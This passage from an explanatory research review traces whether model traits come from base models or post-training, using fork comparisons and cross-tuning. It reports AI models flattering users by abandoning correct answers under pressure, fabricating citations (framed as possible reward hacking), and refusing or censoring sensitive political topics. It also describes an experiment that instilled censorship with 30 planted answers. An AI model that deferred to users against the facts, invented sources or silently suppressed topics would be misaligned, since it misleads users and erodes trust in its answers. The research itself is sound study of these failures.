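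A small amount of training had a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading hint. On a fixed set of prompts in chat format, the resulting models gave the suggested wrong answer 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Caving in chat format can therefore be a side effect of simply turning a base model into an assistant. Every developer does that, so caving that appears after post-training is weak evidence about any one developer's choices.

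### Finding the right parent, if it is public

The calculation also requires the checkpoint from which post-training actually started, which may not be the one the developer released as the base. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, ran into this with OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute. They compared the weights of the released assistant with those of several earlier checkpoints, using cosine similarity. If $u$ and $v$ are corresponding sets of weights from two checkpoints, their similarity is

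$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the weights point in the same direction, and unrelated networks should score near 0. The researchers took the median value across weight matrices. The released base scored about 0, while the last checkpoint from one of the mid-training runs scored 0.995. Earlier checkpoints from the same run scored lower (0.973 and 0.990), as they should if the last one was the parent. For Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, the released base matched closely, at 0.9999 and 0.987.

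Someone who had used OLMo's released base as the baseline would have mistaken differences between two separate networks for effects of post-training. Comparing weights takes little compute and can catch this mistake, but it may not distinguish neighbouring checkpoints, so the developer's documentation still matters. Some models may not come from a single run. For example, the Allen Institute merged several mid-training runs to make the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2.

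None of this is possible for models whose weights are private, including the Claude and GPT models behind many of the better-supported house views so far, such as Anthropic's habit of naming the user's feelings. Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that a researcher who has only the post-trained versions can't separate the effect of post-training from everything else that makes each model different. Outsiders can show that the Claude and GPT models differ, but only the companies can test their base models.

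### Political stances before and after post-training

Among open models, neutrality on political questions is a simple case to calculate. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests political stances with politicians' social media posts, and reports how often three models gave neutral answers:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 11.4% | 11.4 |
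| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% | 11.1 |

The released Qwen model was neutral 4.8 points more often than the released Llama model. Post-training raised neutrality by almost the same amount in both, so the gap comes from their base models. Gemma's increase was nearly 8 points larger than either of the others. The extra increase may reflect a Google house view, but one model per company isn't enough to establish that. The rise in all three models is better evidence of a general practice, and the paper suggests that developers may be encouraging neutrality.

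Counting neutral and unsure answers can reverse another result. Qwen's score on the study's consistency measure fell from 56.5% to 54.2% after post-training when those answers were included, but rose from 63.0% to 70.3% when they were excluded.

A model may give more neutral answers after post-training and still keep its political associations. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure inside the model intact. This finding covers only one post-training process, which used several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO but no reinforcement learning.

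Ceron and colleagues, whose counts of left- and right-leaning pretraining documents appeared earlier, also followed the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 through post-training. They used 239 policy statements from European voting guides, such as one calling for free childcare at least three days a week. Each statement had 72 versions, and the model answered each version 30 times. The researchers then scored a model's stance on eight policy issues from -1 to 1. For the training data, they calculated a comparable score from the number of documents that support a policy ($S$) and the number that oppose it ($O$):

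$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

Political documents made up about 2.5% of the post-training data, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining collections, but they were more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to one in the fine-tuning data and 4.5 to one in the preference data. On each of the eight issues, all the OLMo 3 checkpoints, including the base model, leaned in the same direction, though the base model had no statistically significant stance on two of them.

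The correlation between a checkpoint's stances and those in its training data was already 0.91 or 0.92 for the base model, compared with 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after DPO. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that the match between data and model forms during pretraining. The direction of the stances supports that reading, but the correlations are weaker evidence. Each is based on only eight issues, so the base model's correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to nearly 1. Correlation also ignores the strength of stances, so it would be exactly the same if fine-tuning had doubled every stance.

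A close match also doesn't show which data the model learned from. The four pretraining collections in the study, from three different developers, had very similar stances (an average correlation of 0.96), so one developer's model would probably match another developer's data almost as well as its own. The study therefore gives more evidence about when political stances form than about what the Allen Institute did differently.

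A result in *Whose Norms?* (2026) bears more directly on developers. The paper tests whether models side with a cultural norm or a person's own preference when the two conflict. Post-training moved Llama clearly, and Qwen slightly, towards personal preferences. It moved DeepSeek's and Mistral's models towards cultural norms, Mistral's the furthest. An effect common to all post-training can't explain movement in opposite directions. But the four models started from different bases, and the same training could conceivably push two bases in different directions.

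### Stereotypes that form early

Yahia and colleagues tracked social stereotypes across more than 780 checkpoints. Early checkpoints can't answer questions reliably, and some favour one answer letter regardless of the question, so the researchers relied mainly on pairs of sentences. In one pair, one sentence says that Italy is known for being full of lazy people, and the other says it is known for being full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. This method works equally well before and after post-training because the model doesn't have to answer anything.

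In OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, along with the model's general grasp of language. The score then stayed fairly stable through mid-training and post-training. The model tended to favour a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in the pretraining text.

For three model families, Yahia and colleagues also measured how strongly the model preferred stereotyped sentences before and after post-training:

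| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | -2.6% | +14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | -4.0% | +9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | -0.4% | -1.8% | -8.9% |

The small declines for race are all within the margin of error. Profession is the best candidate for a difference between developers, because Llama's 95% interval doesn't overlap either of the other two, but the comparison includes only one small model from each of the three developers.

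Chance can also produce large differences between base models. The researchers examined ten Pythia models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices. Overall bias scores differed by at most 3.9 points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19.4. That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the gap amounts to 14 pairs. Two companies' base models could therefore differ this much on physical appearance even if the companies had made the same choices.

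Differences in training data had a modest effect on the overall score. Across 25 models whose training data varied in sources and quality filters, overall scores on one of the two sentence tests ranged from 59.4% to 63.7%. Scores for individual types of bias changed less predictably. For instance, removing Reddit data changed the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that reducing bias effectively requires changes to pretraining. That may be right for the associations they measured, but they measured sentence probabilities, which can differ from what an assistant tells a user. A developer could teach its models to abstain from answering questions about social groups while barely changing those probabilities. Jeong and colleagues found that such abstention was the main effect of instruction tuning.

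### Invented citations, stage by stage

Researchers can find where in post-training a change happens by testing intermediate checkpoints. Naboulsi did this for invented citations, and published his hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model. He used three sets of checkpoints, each with a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after DPO and the final release. Two sets were Tülu 3 models built on Llama 3.1, and the third was OLMo 2 13B. Each checkpoint answered 900 questions about law, medicine and academic research under four different prompts, which gave 43,200 answers.

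Some questions called for well-known works, some for obscure ones, and some had no correct citation. For the obscure works, the estimated chance that an answer contained an invented citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Across all questions, the odds of an invented citation were 10 times those of the base models after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times after DPO, and they did not rise further in the final models. Most of the change therefore came early in post-training. Bhatia and colleagues similarly found that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's expressed values.

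Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, the rise was not steepest for obscure works, where models are most likely to make something up. This was still true after he added three more checkpoints to increase the study's statistical power.

Part of the overall rise reflects how rarely base models cite anything. An answer with no citations counted as free of invented ones, and the share of answers with at least one citation changed dramatically:

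| Models | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

The low starting rate is therefore not evidence that base models are more careful. Naboulsi's more convincing result comes from varying the prompt within each model. Asking for at least two citations raised the rate of invented ones from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models, a difference in differences of 47.8 points. In post-trained models, asking for citations also produced 28 points more fabrication than asking for a longer answer, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. Adjusting for the number of citations shrank the effect considerably but did not remove it.

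The base version of Qwen2.5 72B, one of the added checkpoints, complicates the contrast with base models. When asked for citations, it invented them in 71.7% of its answers, up from 47.8%, as a post-trained model might. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The model's pretraining text may have included many examples of assistant-like behaviour, as Olmo 3's mid-training did. Whatever the reason, different companies' "base" models may not be comparable starting points.

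The Allen Institute developed the post-training for both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, so the original 12 checkpoints can't be used to compare developers. The three added later came from Meta and Alibaba, but the analysis pools them with the rest. The study therefore provides good evidence about a training stage but almost none about house views. It also can't show that rewarding well-sourced answers caused the fabrication, since Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training.

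### Parts of the network that exist before post-training

A trait that appears only after post-training may still depend on parts of the network that pretraining built. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts that make a model adopt a user's wrong answer. They focused on attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. They ran each question with and without the user's opinion. They then inserted one head's output from the run without the opinion into the other run and measured how far the model moved back toward its original answer.

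They found heads in earlier layers that carry the user's opinion and heads in later layers that retrieve the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same in the base and post-trained models. Post-training hardly changed the strength of the retrieval heads, but the ten strongest opinion heads in the post-trained model had, on average, more than twice the effect that the same heads had in the base model (0.116 compared with 0.051).

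Chen and colleagues replaced "I believe the answer is" with "The answer is" for both models, because a base model doesn't consistently treat "I" as referring to a particular speaker in a conversation. However, the post-trained model still received its prompts in chat format, while the base model received them in plain text. Format strongly affects caving, so this difference could account for some of the doubling.

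Gupta and colleagues found further evidence that the heads predate post-training. Resetting eight heads in three post-trained models from Meta, Alibaba and Google undid 69% to 92% of the answers that hints had changed. When the researchers copied some of the base model's weights for such heads into two post-trained models, hints changed the models' answers almost as often as before, so those weights don't seem to explain the change in behaviour. It may come from the input the heads receive from other layers, since swapping attention patterns in six middle layers moved each checkpoint in two pairs most of the way towards the other's behaviour.

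Even if models from several companies share this mechanism, the companies may differ in how strongly they train models to use it. Meta's assistant and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 8B both started from the Llama 3.1 8B base. On the same questions, a misleading hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 15 to 16 points less in Meta's model than in Tülu. Since both models started from the same base, the gap must come from what the two teams did afterwards.

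## Comparing models that different teams trained from the same base

Forks such as Meta's Llama assistant and Tülu 3 8B are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on house views. They share a base, so pretraining data, architecture and the luck of the pretraining run can't explain a difference between them. In the difference in differences, the two base scores are the same number and cancel:

$$(\text{post}_A - \text{base}) - (\text{post}_B - \text{base}) = \text{post}_A - \text{post}_B$$

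Because both released models start from the same base, the difference between them equals the difference between the effects of the two teams' post-training. Researchers don't need to test the base, so they don't have to find a format that suits both base and post-trained models. However, this comparison can't detect house views that come from a developer's choice of pretraining data.

### Planting the first answer

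*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) studies how models yield to users, using models that different teams trained from the same base. It tests 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, in 30 lineages (training paths from a base to a released model). Three of the teams trained models from both the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 bases: Meta (Instruct), the Allen Institute (Tülu 3), and Nous Research (Hermes 3).

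Each trial opens with one of 240 short first-person stories. In one, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable, and the researchers write the assistant's one-word verdict themselves. They run every story twice, once with each verdict. In the next turn, the user states an opinion ("I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was acceptable"), questions the answer without suggesting a different one ("Are you sure?"), or makes a neutral remark. The model then gives a second verdict, and the researchers record the probabilities of the two possible verdicts.

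Planting the verdict gives every checkpoint the same starting point and lets the researchers use every story, whereas Gupta and colleagues had to drop questions that a model first got wrong. But a change of verdict isn't always a fault, since the model may be abandoning a bad answer that the researchers planted.

Huang and Cai measure two things. Capitulation is how much more often a model abandons the planted verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark:

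$$S_{\text{op}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\left[\text{flip}(r, \text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(r, \text{neutral})\right]$$

Here $r$ is the planted verdict, and flip is the probability that the model abandons it. The neutral remark matters because some models abandon the verdict without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B did so 46% of the time after the neutral remark.

Deference is how far the second verdict follows the user's words, whatever the planted verdict:

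$$\delta = \frac{1}{4}\left[P(W,W) + P(A,W) - P(W,A) - P(A,A)\right]$$

$P$ is the probability that the second verdict is "wrong". The first letter in the brackets is the planted verdict and the second is the user's opinion ($W$ for wrong, $A$ for acceptable). A model that always repeated the user's opinion would score 0.5, and one that ignored it would score 0.

In the peanut story, Hermes 3 8B abandoned the planted verdict with a probability of 0.12 after the neutral remark and 0.94 after an opposing opinion. For Meta's Instruct model, the same change of wording raised the probability only from 0.49 to 0.60. Each figure is an average over the two planted verdicts, so an average of 0.94 means that Hermes 3 abandoned each verdict with a probability of at least 0.88. It must therefore usually have agreed with the user even when the user called the deed acceptable.

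Meta's figures are harder to interpret because its model may simply have given the same verdict whichever answer was planted. A model that called the deed wrong every time would always abandon a planted "acceptable" and never abandon a planted "wrong", for an average of 0.5. Huang and Cai also chose this story for its unusually large contrast. On another story, two OLMo 3 7B models, both from the Allen Institute, differed almost as much, with capitulation of 0.80 and 0.18.

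### How much the forks yield

Averaged over all the stories, models usually already yield before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the training data began to include instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first measured checkpoint. Apertus 8B, an open model from Switzerland, yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, which raised capitulation from 0.10 to 0.27. The median change between base and release was 0.11 across lineages, with capitulation rising in some and falling in others.

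The models that the three teams built on Llama 3.1 capitulate to different degrees. The table shows capitulation on a second test, which uses 240 factual claims instead of the moral stories.

| Model | 8B: plain text, chat format | 70B: plain text, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.06, 0.13 | 0.20, 0.23 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.12, 0.23 | 0.13, 0.15 |
| Meta Instruct | 0.22, 0.37 | 0.09, 0.11 |
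| Hermes 3 | 0.25, 0.31 | 0.16, 0.26 |

Meta's model yielded more than Tülu 3 at 8B and less at 70B, in both formats. Testing only one size would have led to the wrong conclusion about the two teams. The result also depends on the type of pressure, since Tülu 3 8B yielded more than Meta's 8B model to the misleading hints in the previous section.

Hermes 3 yielded more than Tülu 3 in all four comparisons, which makes it the better candidate for a house habit. Its training may explain this. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) says the training data "strongly encourages" the model to follow prompts exactly and neutrally, and contrasts this with commercial models that may refuse on moral grounds. A model trained that way might also follow a user's opinion. This explanation is a guess, and two sizes of one model are weak evidence about a team.

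### Which questions they yield on

Two models with the same average can yield to pressure on entirely different stories. Huang and Cai therefore also record, for each story, how much the odds of a model abandoning its verdict shift under pressure. They call this record an item map and ask how well one checkpoint's map predicts a released model's.

Two maps could match just because some stories make every model waver, with or without pressure. To remove this effect, the researchers first predict the released model's map from the other checkpoint's unpressured profile, which is 16 numbers per story describing its answers when the user applies no pressure. Then they add that checkpoint's map to the prediction and calculate how much the error shrinks:

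$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{SSE}(\text{profile} + \text{map})}{\text{SSE}(\text{profile})}$$

SSE is the sum of squared errors, on stories held back from the fitting. If the profile alone leaves an error of 100 and adding the map cuts it to 15, then $I$ is 0.85. A value of 0 means that the map adds nothing. These are the results for opposing opinions about the moral stories, in plain text:

| Released model | Base | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Best other fork |
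|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 (Meta) |
| Tülu 3 70B | -0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 (Hermes 3) |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 (Think) |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 (Instruct) |
| OLMo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 (Think) |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 (Instruct) |

For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own DPO checkpoint removes 85% of the remaining error and Meta's fork removes 19%. The DPO checkpoint's advantage is unsurprising, because it was already nearly the same model, with only the reinforcement learning stage left before release. The SFT checkpoint is a harder test, and it still predicts more than twice as well as Meta's fork. The base predicts almost nothing, so the pattern must have formed during post-training. The same holds for factual claims, where the DPO checkpoint scores 0.76 and the best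 other fork scores 0.02 with all 13 of the user's lines included.

In five of the six rows, another fork predicts the released model better than the base does, most clearly at 70B. Post-training therefore seems to give forks something in common, whether because teams use similar data or because any training as an assistant has this effect.

The OLMo 3 rows matter most for house views. The Allen Institute made both the Think (reasoning) and Instruct (direct-answer) models, and started each Instruct model from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. Yet at 7B the two predict each other no better than Meta's fork predicts Tülu 3 8B. The questions on which a model yields are therefore specific to one training route, and we can infer little about the developer from them.

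Huang and Cai also checked whether this matters to an auditor looking for a model's weak spots. They took the fifth of the stories (48 of 240) on which Tülu 3 70B's written replies gave way most, and counted how many of them an auditor would have picked using each source. The model's own DPO checkpoint gave a precision of 0.90, or about 43 stories. Another team's fork of the same base gave 0.50, or 24 stories, compared with about 10 for random picking. An auditor could therefore get some use from that fork, but would miss half of the stories.

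Models trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base are an exception. The Allen Institute made five of these from OLMo 3 7B. The share of a model's map that the base predicted ranged from 0.33 for the model trained to follow instructions to 0.91 for code and 0.94 for mathematics. That ordering makes sense if training on mathematics leaves a model's responses to pressure mostly unchanged. In chat format, though, the range was 0.05 to 0.76, so the inheritance depends partly on how the researchers present the conversation.

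A fork's internal activations contain somewhat more information about other forks than its answers do. When Huang and Cai added activations to the prediction, those from Meta's fork explained a further 11% of the error for Tülu 3 8B, and those from the base explained a further 18%. Neither came close to the model's own DPO checkpoint. Some of the gain may be generic, because activations from unrelated models explained up to about 9% more.

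### What a fork comparison leaves mixed together

A difference between models trained from the same base can be attributed only to post-training as a whole, because teams usually choose different data, training objectives and lengths of training. For this reason, Huang and Cai say they can locate changes but can't isolate which part of post-training caused them. If Hermes 3 really does yield more than Tülu 3, the cause could be the example answers it was trained on, the lack of a stage that Tülu 3 had, or more training.

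The differences between the models could also be due to chance. Huang and Cai's error margins cover variation between stories but not between training runs, because each team released one run per model. If the Allen Institute repeated Tülu 3's post-training and changed only the random order of the data, the second model might yield on different stories too. The map would then reflect chance in the training run rather than any team's choices. A second run from each team would settle this, since a team's effect should be larger than the difference between its own two runs.

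The measurements are also limited because the models chose between only two words, all the stories and claims were in English, and the Think models could not reason before answering. Comparing forks of one base cannot test whether a recipe's effect depends on the base, but cross-tuning can.

### Whose answers did the fork learn from?

Even a clean difference between two forks may not originate with the teams that trained them, because much post-training data consists of answers written or graded by models, often another developer's. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes taking prompts from public datasets and generating more for particular skills. For the preference data, a GPT model judged answers from a pool that included Tülu's own models and others. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the documentation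 doesn't specify which model wrote each answer. So OpenAI's model influenced which answers counted as better, and the answers themselves came from an unknown mix of developers' models.

The evidence that Hermes 3 learned from the output of OpenAI's models is indirect. Its lead author had earlier compiled OpenHermes 2.5, a dataset of a million mostly machine-written samples. *JetMoE* (2024) lists the dataset's sources, several of which are collections of GPT-4 conversations or answers. If Hermes 3 learned from similar material, some of its habits could come from OpenAI's models, but an older dataset can't establish that.

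Blank and colleagues show how much it can matter which model writes the training answers. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answers correctly, pushed back in 11 ways, and counted how often a model switched to a wrong answer. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. In half of the DPO data, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B had written all the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B all the rejected ones. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels, making the smaller model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

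Nobody could have seen this coming by reading the data. Of roughly 260,000 examples, only 11 included a user correcting a fact, and in none of them did the model give in wrongly. Blank and colleagues propose that when different models write the preferred and the rejected answers, DPO rewards every systematic difference between the writers, not only the difference in quality. If $s_C$ is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred answers and $s_R$ that of the model that wrote the rejected ones, the student's rate should rise with

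$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

Qwen3 32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B, a ratio whose natural log is 3.1. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, which fits the idea that most of DPO's effect comes from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers.

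They then trained their own fork to avoid the confounding in the released ones. They started from Tülu 3 8B's SFT checkpoint and kept the prompts from its preference data, but replaced the answers with ones from the same two Qwen models. The original DPO stage had slightly lowered sycophancy, whereas DPO with the new answers more than doubled it. The base model, earlier training and prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the answers and how they were paired.

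Pairing a more sycophantic writer with a less sycophantic one raised sycophancy, whoever made the two models. The 15 pairs of writers also included Llama and OLMo 2 models, which followed the same trend, so it would be wrong to conclude that OLMo 3 got a house view from Alibaba. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so a gap in skill may also contribute. The Allen Institute is still responsible for the result because it chose that pairing, even though it wrote none of the text and presumably didn't want the sycophancy.

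### R1 1776: a second team retrains a finished model

A team can also start from another company's finished assistant and try to remove a behavior. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, and users soon noticed how it handled topics that are sensitive in China. In an example from eWeek, R1 was asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. It avoided any financial prediction and restated China's claim to Taiwan. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, a version of R1 with further post-training intended to remove this censorship, answered with an analysis of possible Chinese retaliation.

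Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples of its own. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran a larger independent test in *R1dacted*. They collected questions on sensitive Chinese topics, discarded those that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 1776 censored none of them. R1's own rate is 100% only because of how the questions were selected, but chance can't explain a drop to zero. The test doesn't show whether Perplexity's training introduced slants on other subjects.

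In 97.3% of the cases it censored, R1 gave a stock statement favourable to China without any reasoning, and in the other 2.7% it refused. A study that counted only refusals, as many do, would have missed nearly all of this censorship.

R1's censorship has most of the features of a house view. Another DeepSeek model, V3, censored 13.4% of the same questions, and the American models showed no such pattern. But little of the censorship passed to models trained on R1's text. DeepSeek had fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples to pass on R1's reasoning, and Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored at most 0.3% of the questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, and the resulting Qwen model censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. This suggests that models pick up censorship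 easily when the training data contain it, so DeepSeek's samples probably contained very little.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, reached a different result for one of those six models, the 70B built on Llama. They had the model list forbidden topics, then tested each topic with new requests. It refused a wide range of political subjects concerning China, none of which the original Llama model refused. The two studies used different questions and definitions, and it isn't clear which explains the disagreement.

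Rager and colleagues also tested a 70B version of R1 1776 and found that the censorship could return. The model refused none of the sensitive topics when its weights were stored at 16 bits each, but it refused ten groups of them when the weights were rounded to 8 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service had been running the rounded version, a problem it had fixed by April 8, 2025. Since rounding brought the refusals back, Perplexity's training had probably suppressed them without removing the underlying tendency. Anyone comparing forks should therefore test them at the same numerical precision.

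Retraining R1 shows that later training can remove the behaviour, but it does not show that DeepSeek's post-training caused it. As Rager and colleagues note, refusals may result from deliberate training or from an unintended generalization, and distinguishing the two would require the training data. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity did not disclose where R1 1776's new answers came from.

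Microsoft made a fork of R1 for a similar purpose and disclosed more about the data. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the training questions were 110,000 safety examples from the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 and about 350,000 that Microsoft developed, and DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning and answers for all of them. Microsoft says its model answers most of the questions R1 had blocked. If the model still shares some other habit with R1, it could have kept the habit from R1's original weights or relearned it from the R1-generated answers, and comparing the two released models would not show which.

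## Training experiments that separate the base model from the training data

Researchers can separate the influence of a model's base from that of its later training data by doing the training themselves. In cross-tuning, they train each of two base models on each of two datasets. If the base determines a trait, models with the same base will resemble each other whatever data they learned from. If the data determines it, models trained on the same data will resemble each other whatever base they started from. One can write the score of a model that starts from base $i$ and learns from dataset $j$ as

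$$y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + t_j + (bt)_{ij} + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $b_i$ the effect of the base and $t_j$ the effect of the dataset. The term $(bt)_{ij}$ is large if a dataset moves one base further than the other. Chance differences between training runs make up $\varepsilon$, which researchers can estimate by repeating the training with different random seeds.

Recent experiments seem to conflict on whether the base model or the post-training data matters more. Studies of reasoning biases and of reward models point to the base model, while studies of political and social opinions point to the post-training data.

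### Reasoning biases that follow the base

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) introduced cross-tuning to study 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. For example, a model shows anchoring if it chooses a higher allocation after being asked "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" Each bias score is the difference between a model's average answers with and without such a nudge, scaled to lie between -1 and 1. The score is positive if the model makes the error people tend to make and negative if it errs in the opposite direction.

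Itzhak and colleagues used the Allen Institute's OLMo 7B and Google's older T5 11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5's developers had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers chose this pair because the two fine-tuned models had opposite biases on some tests. The biases tested included the certainty effect, a tendency to overvalue outcomes that are certain, and belief bias, a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

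| Bias | OLMo: base, fine-tuned | T5: base, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00, -0.13 | 0.09, 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04, -0.32 | -0.03, 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.03, 0.39 |

They then trained both base models on both datasets, with three random seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models. On the certainty effect and on valid arguments, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive, regardless of the training dataset.

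This result shows a weakness in comparing models before and after post-training. On valid arguments, both bases scored close to zero, while the fine-tuned models were 0.82 apart. A difference-in-differences analysis would attribute that entire gap to the two teams' post-training. Post-training did bring out the bias, but the swap suggests that the base determined its direction. A trait can therefore depend on the base even if it isn't measurable there.

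To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked whether the points group better by base or by dataset. For one model, let $a$ be its average distance to the other models in its group and $b$ its average distance to the models in the other group. Its silhouette score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The averages were:

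| How the models are grouped | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By base | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By fine-tuning dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By an algorithm that sees neither label | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping models by base works better than grouping them by dataset, and at least as well as the algorithm's own grouping. But even the score for grouping by base, 0.104, is low. Models with different bases were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same base.

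Another of the paper's measures, the Calinski-Harabasz index, makes it possible to estimate how much of the variation each factor explains. With two groups, an index of $C$ and $n$ models, the share is

$$\frac{C}{C + n - 2}$$

The index was 2.753 for the base and 1.651 for the dataset. Across the 12 retrained models, or 14 counting the two originals, the base explains about a fifth of the variation and the dataset about an eighth. Grouping the models at random would explain 8% to 10%. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. Their data support the narrower claim that the base mattered more than the choice between these two datasets, and that most of the variation came from neither.

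Some of the remaining variation is due to chance. Bias scores varied slightly more between random seeds than knowledge-test scores did. Averaging over three seeds helped, but the averages still correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with the biases of the original teams' released models. The new models were also imperfect copies because, to save computing power, the researchers used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

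OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the effect of the base model includes more than the effect of pretraining text. A second comparison used versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had already fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations. These models also grouped by base. The comparison did not control how they were trained, but the matching result makes it less likely that LoRA or the unusual pairing of OLMo with T5 produced the main result.

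### Reward models that prefer "freedom" or "love"

A reward model usually starts as a language model too. Its developer trains it on pairs of answers so that the better answer $y_w$ gets a higher score than the worse answer $y_l$, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right)$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to question $x$. If the finished reward model keeps tendencies from its base, it can pass them to every model it helps to train.

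*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had used reward models to score every token in the model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

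In the new study, the researchers asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared words for agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" or "freedom") with words for communion (relationships, as in "love" or "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect values. The effect sizes were moderate (0.40 to 0.43).

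Llama-based models favor freedom only in comparison with Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words in their top ten.

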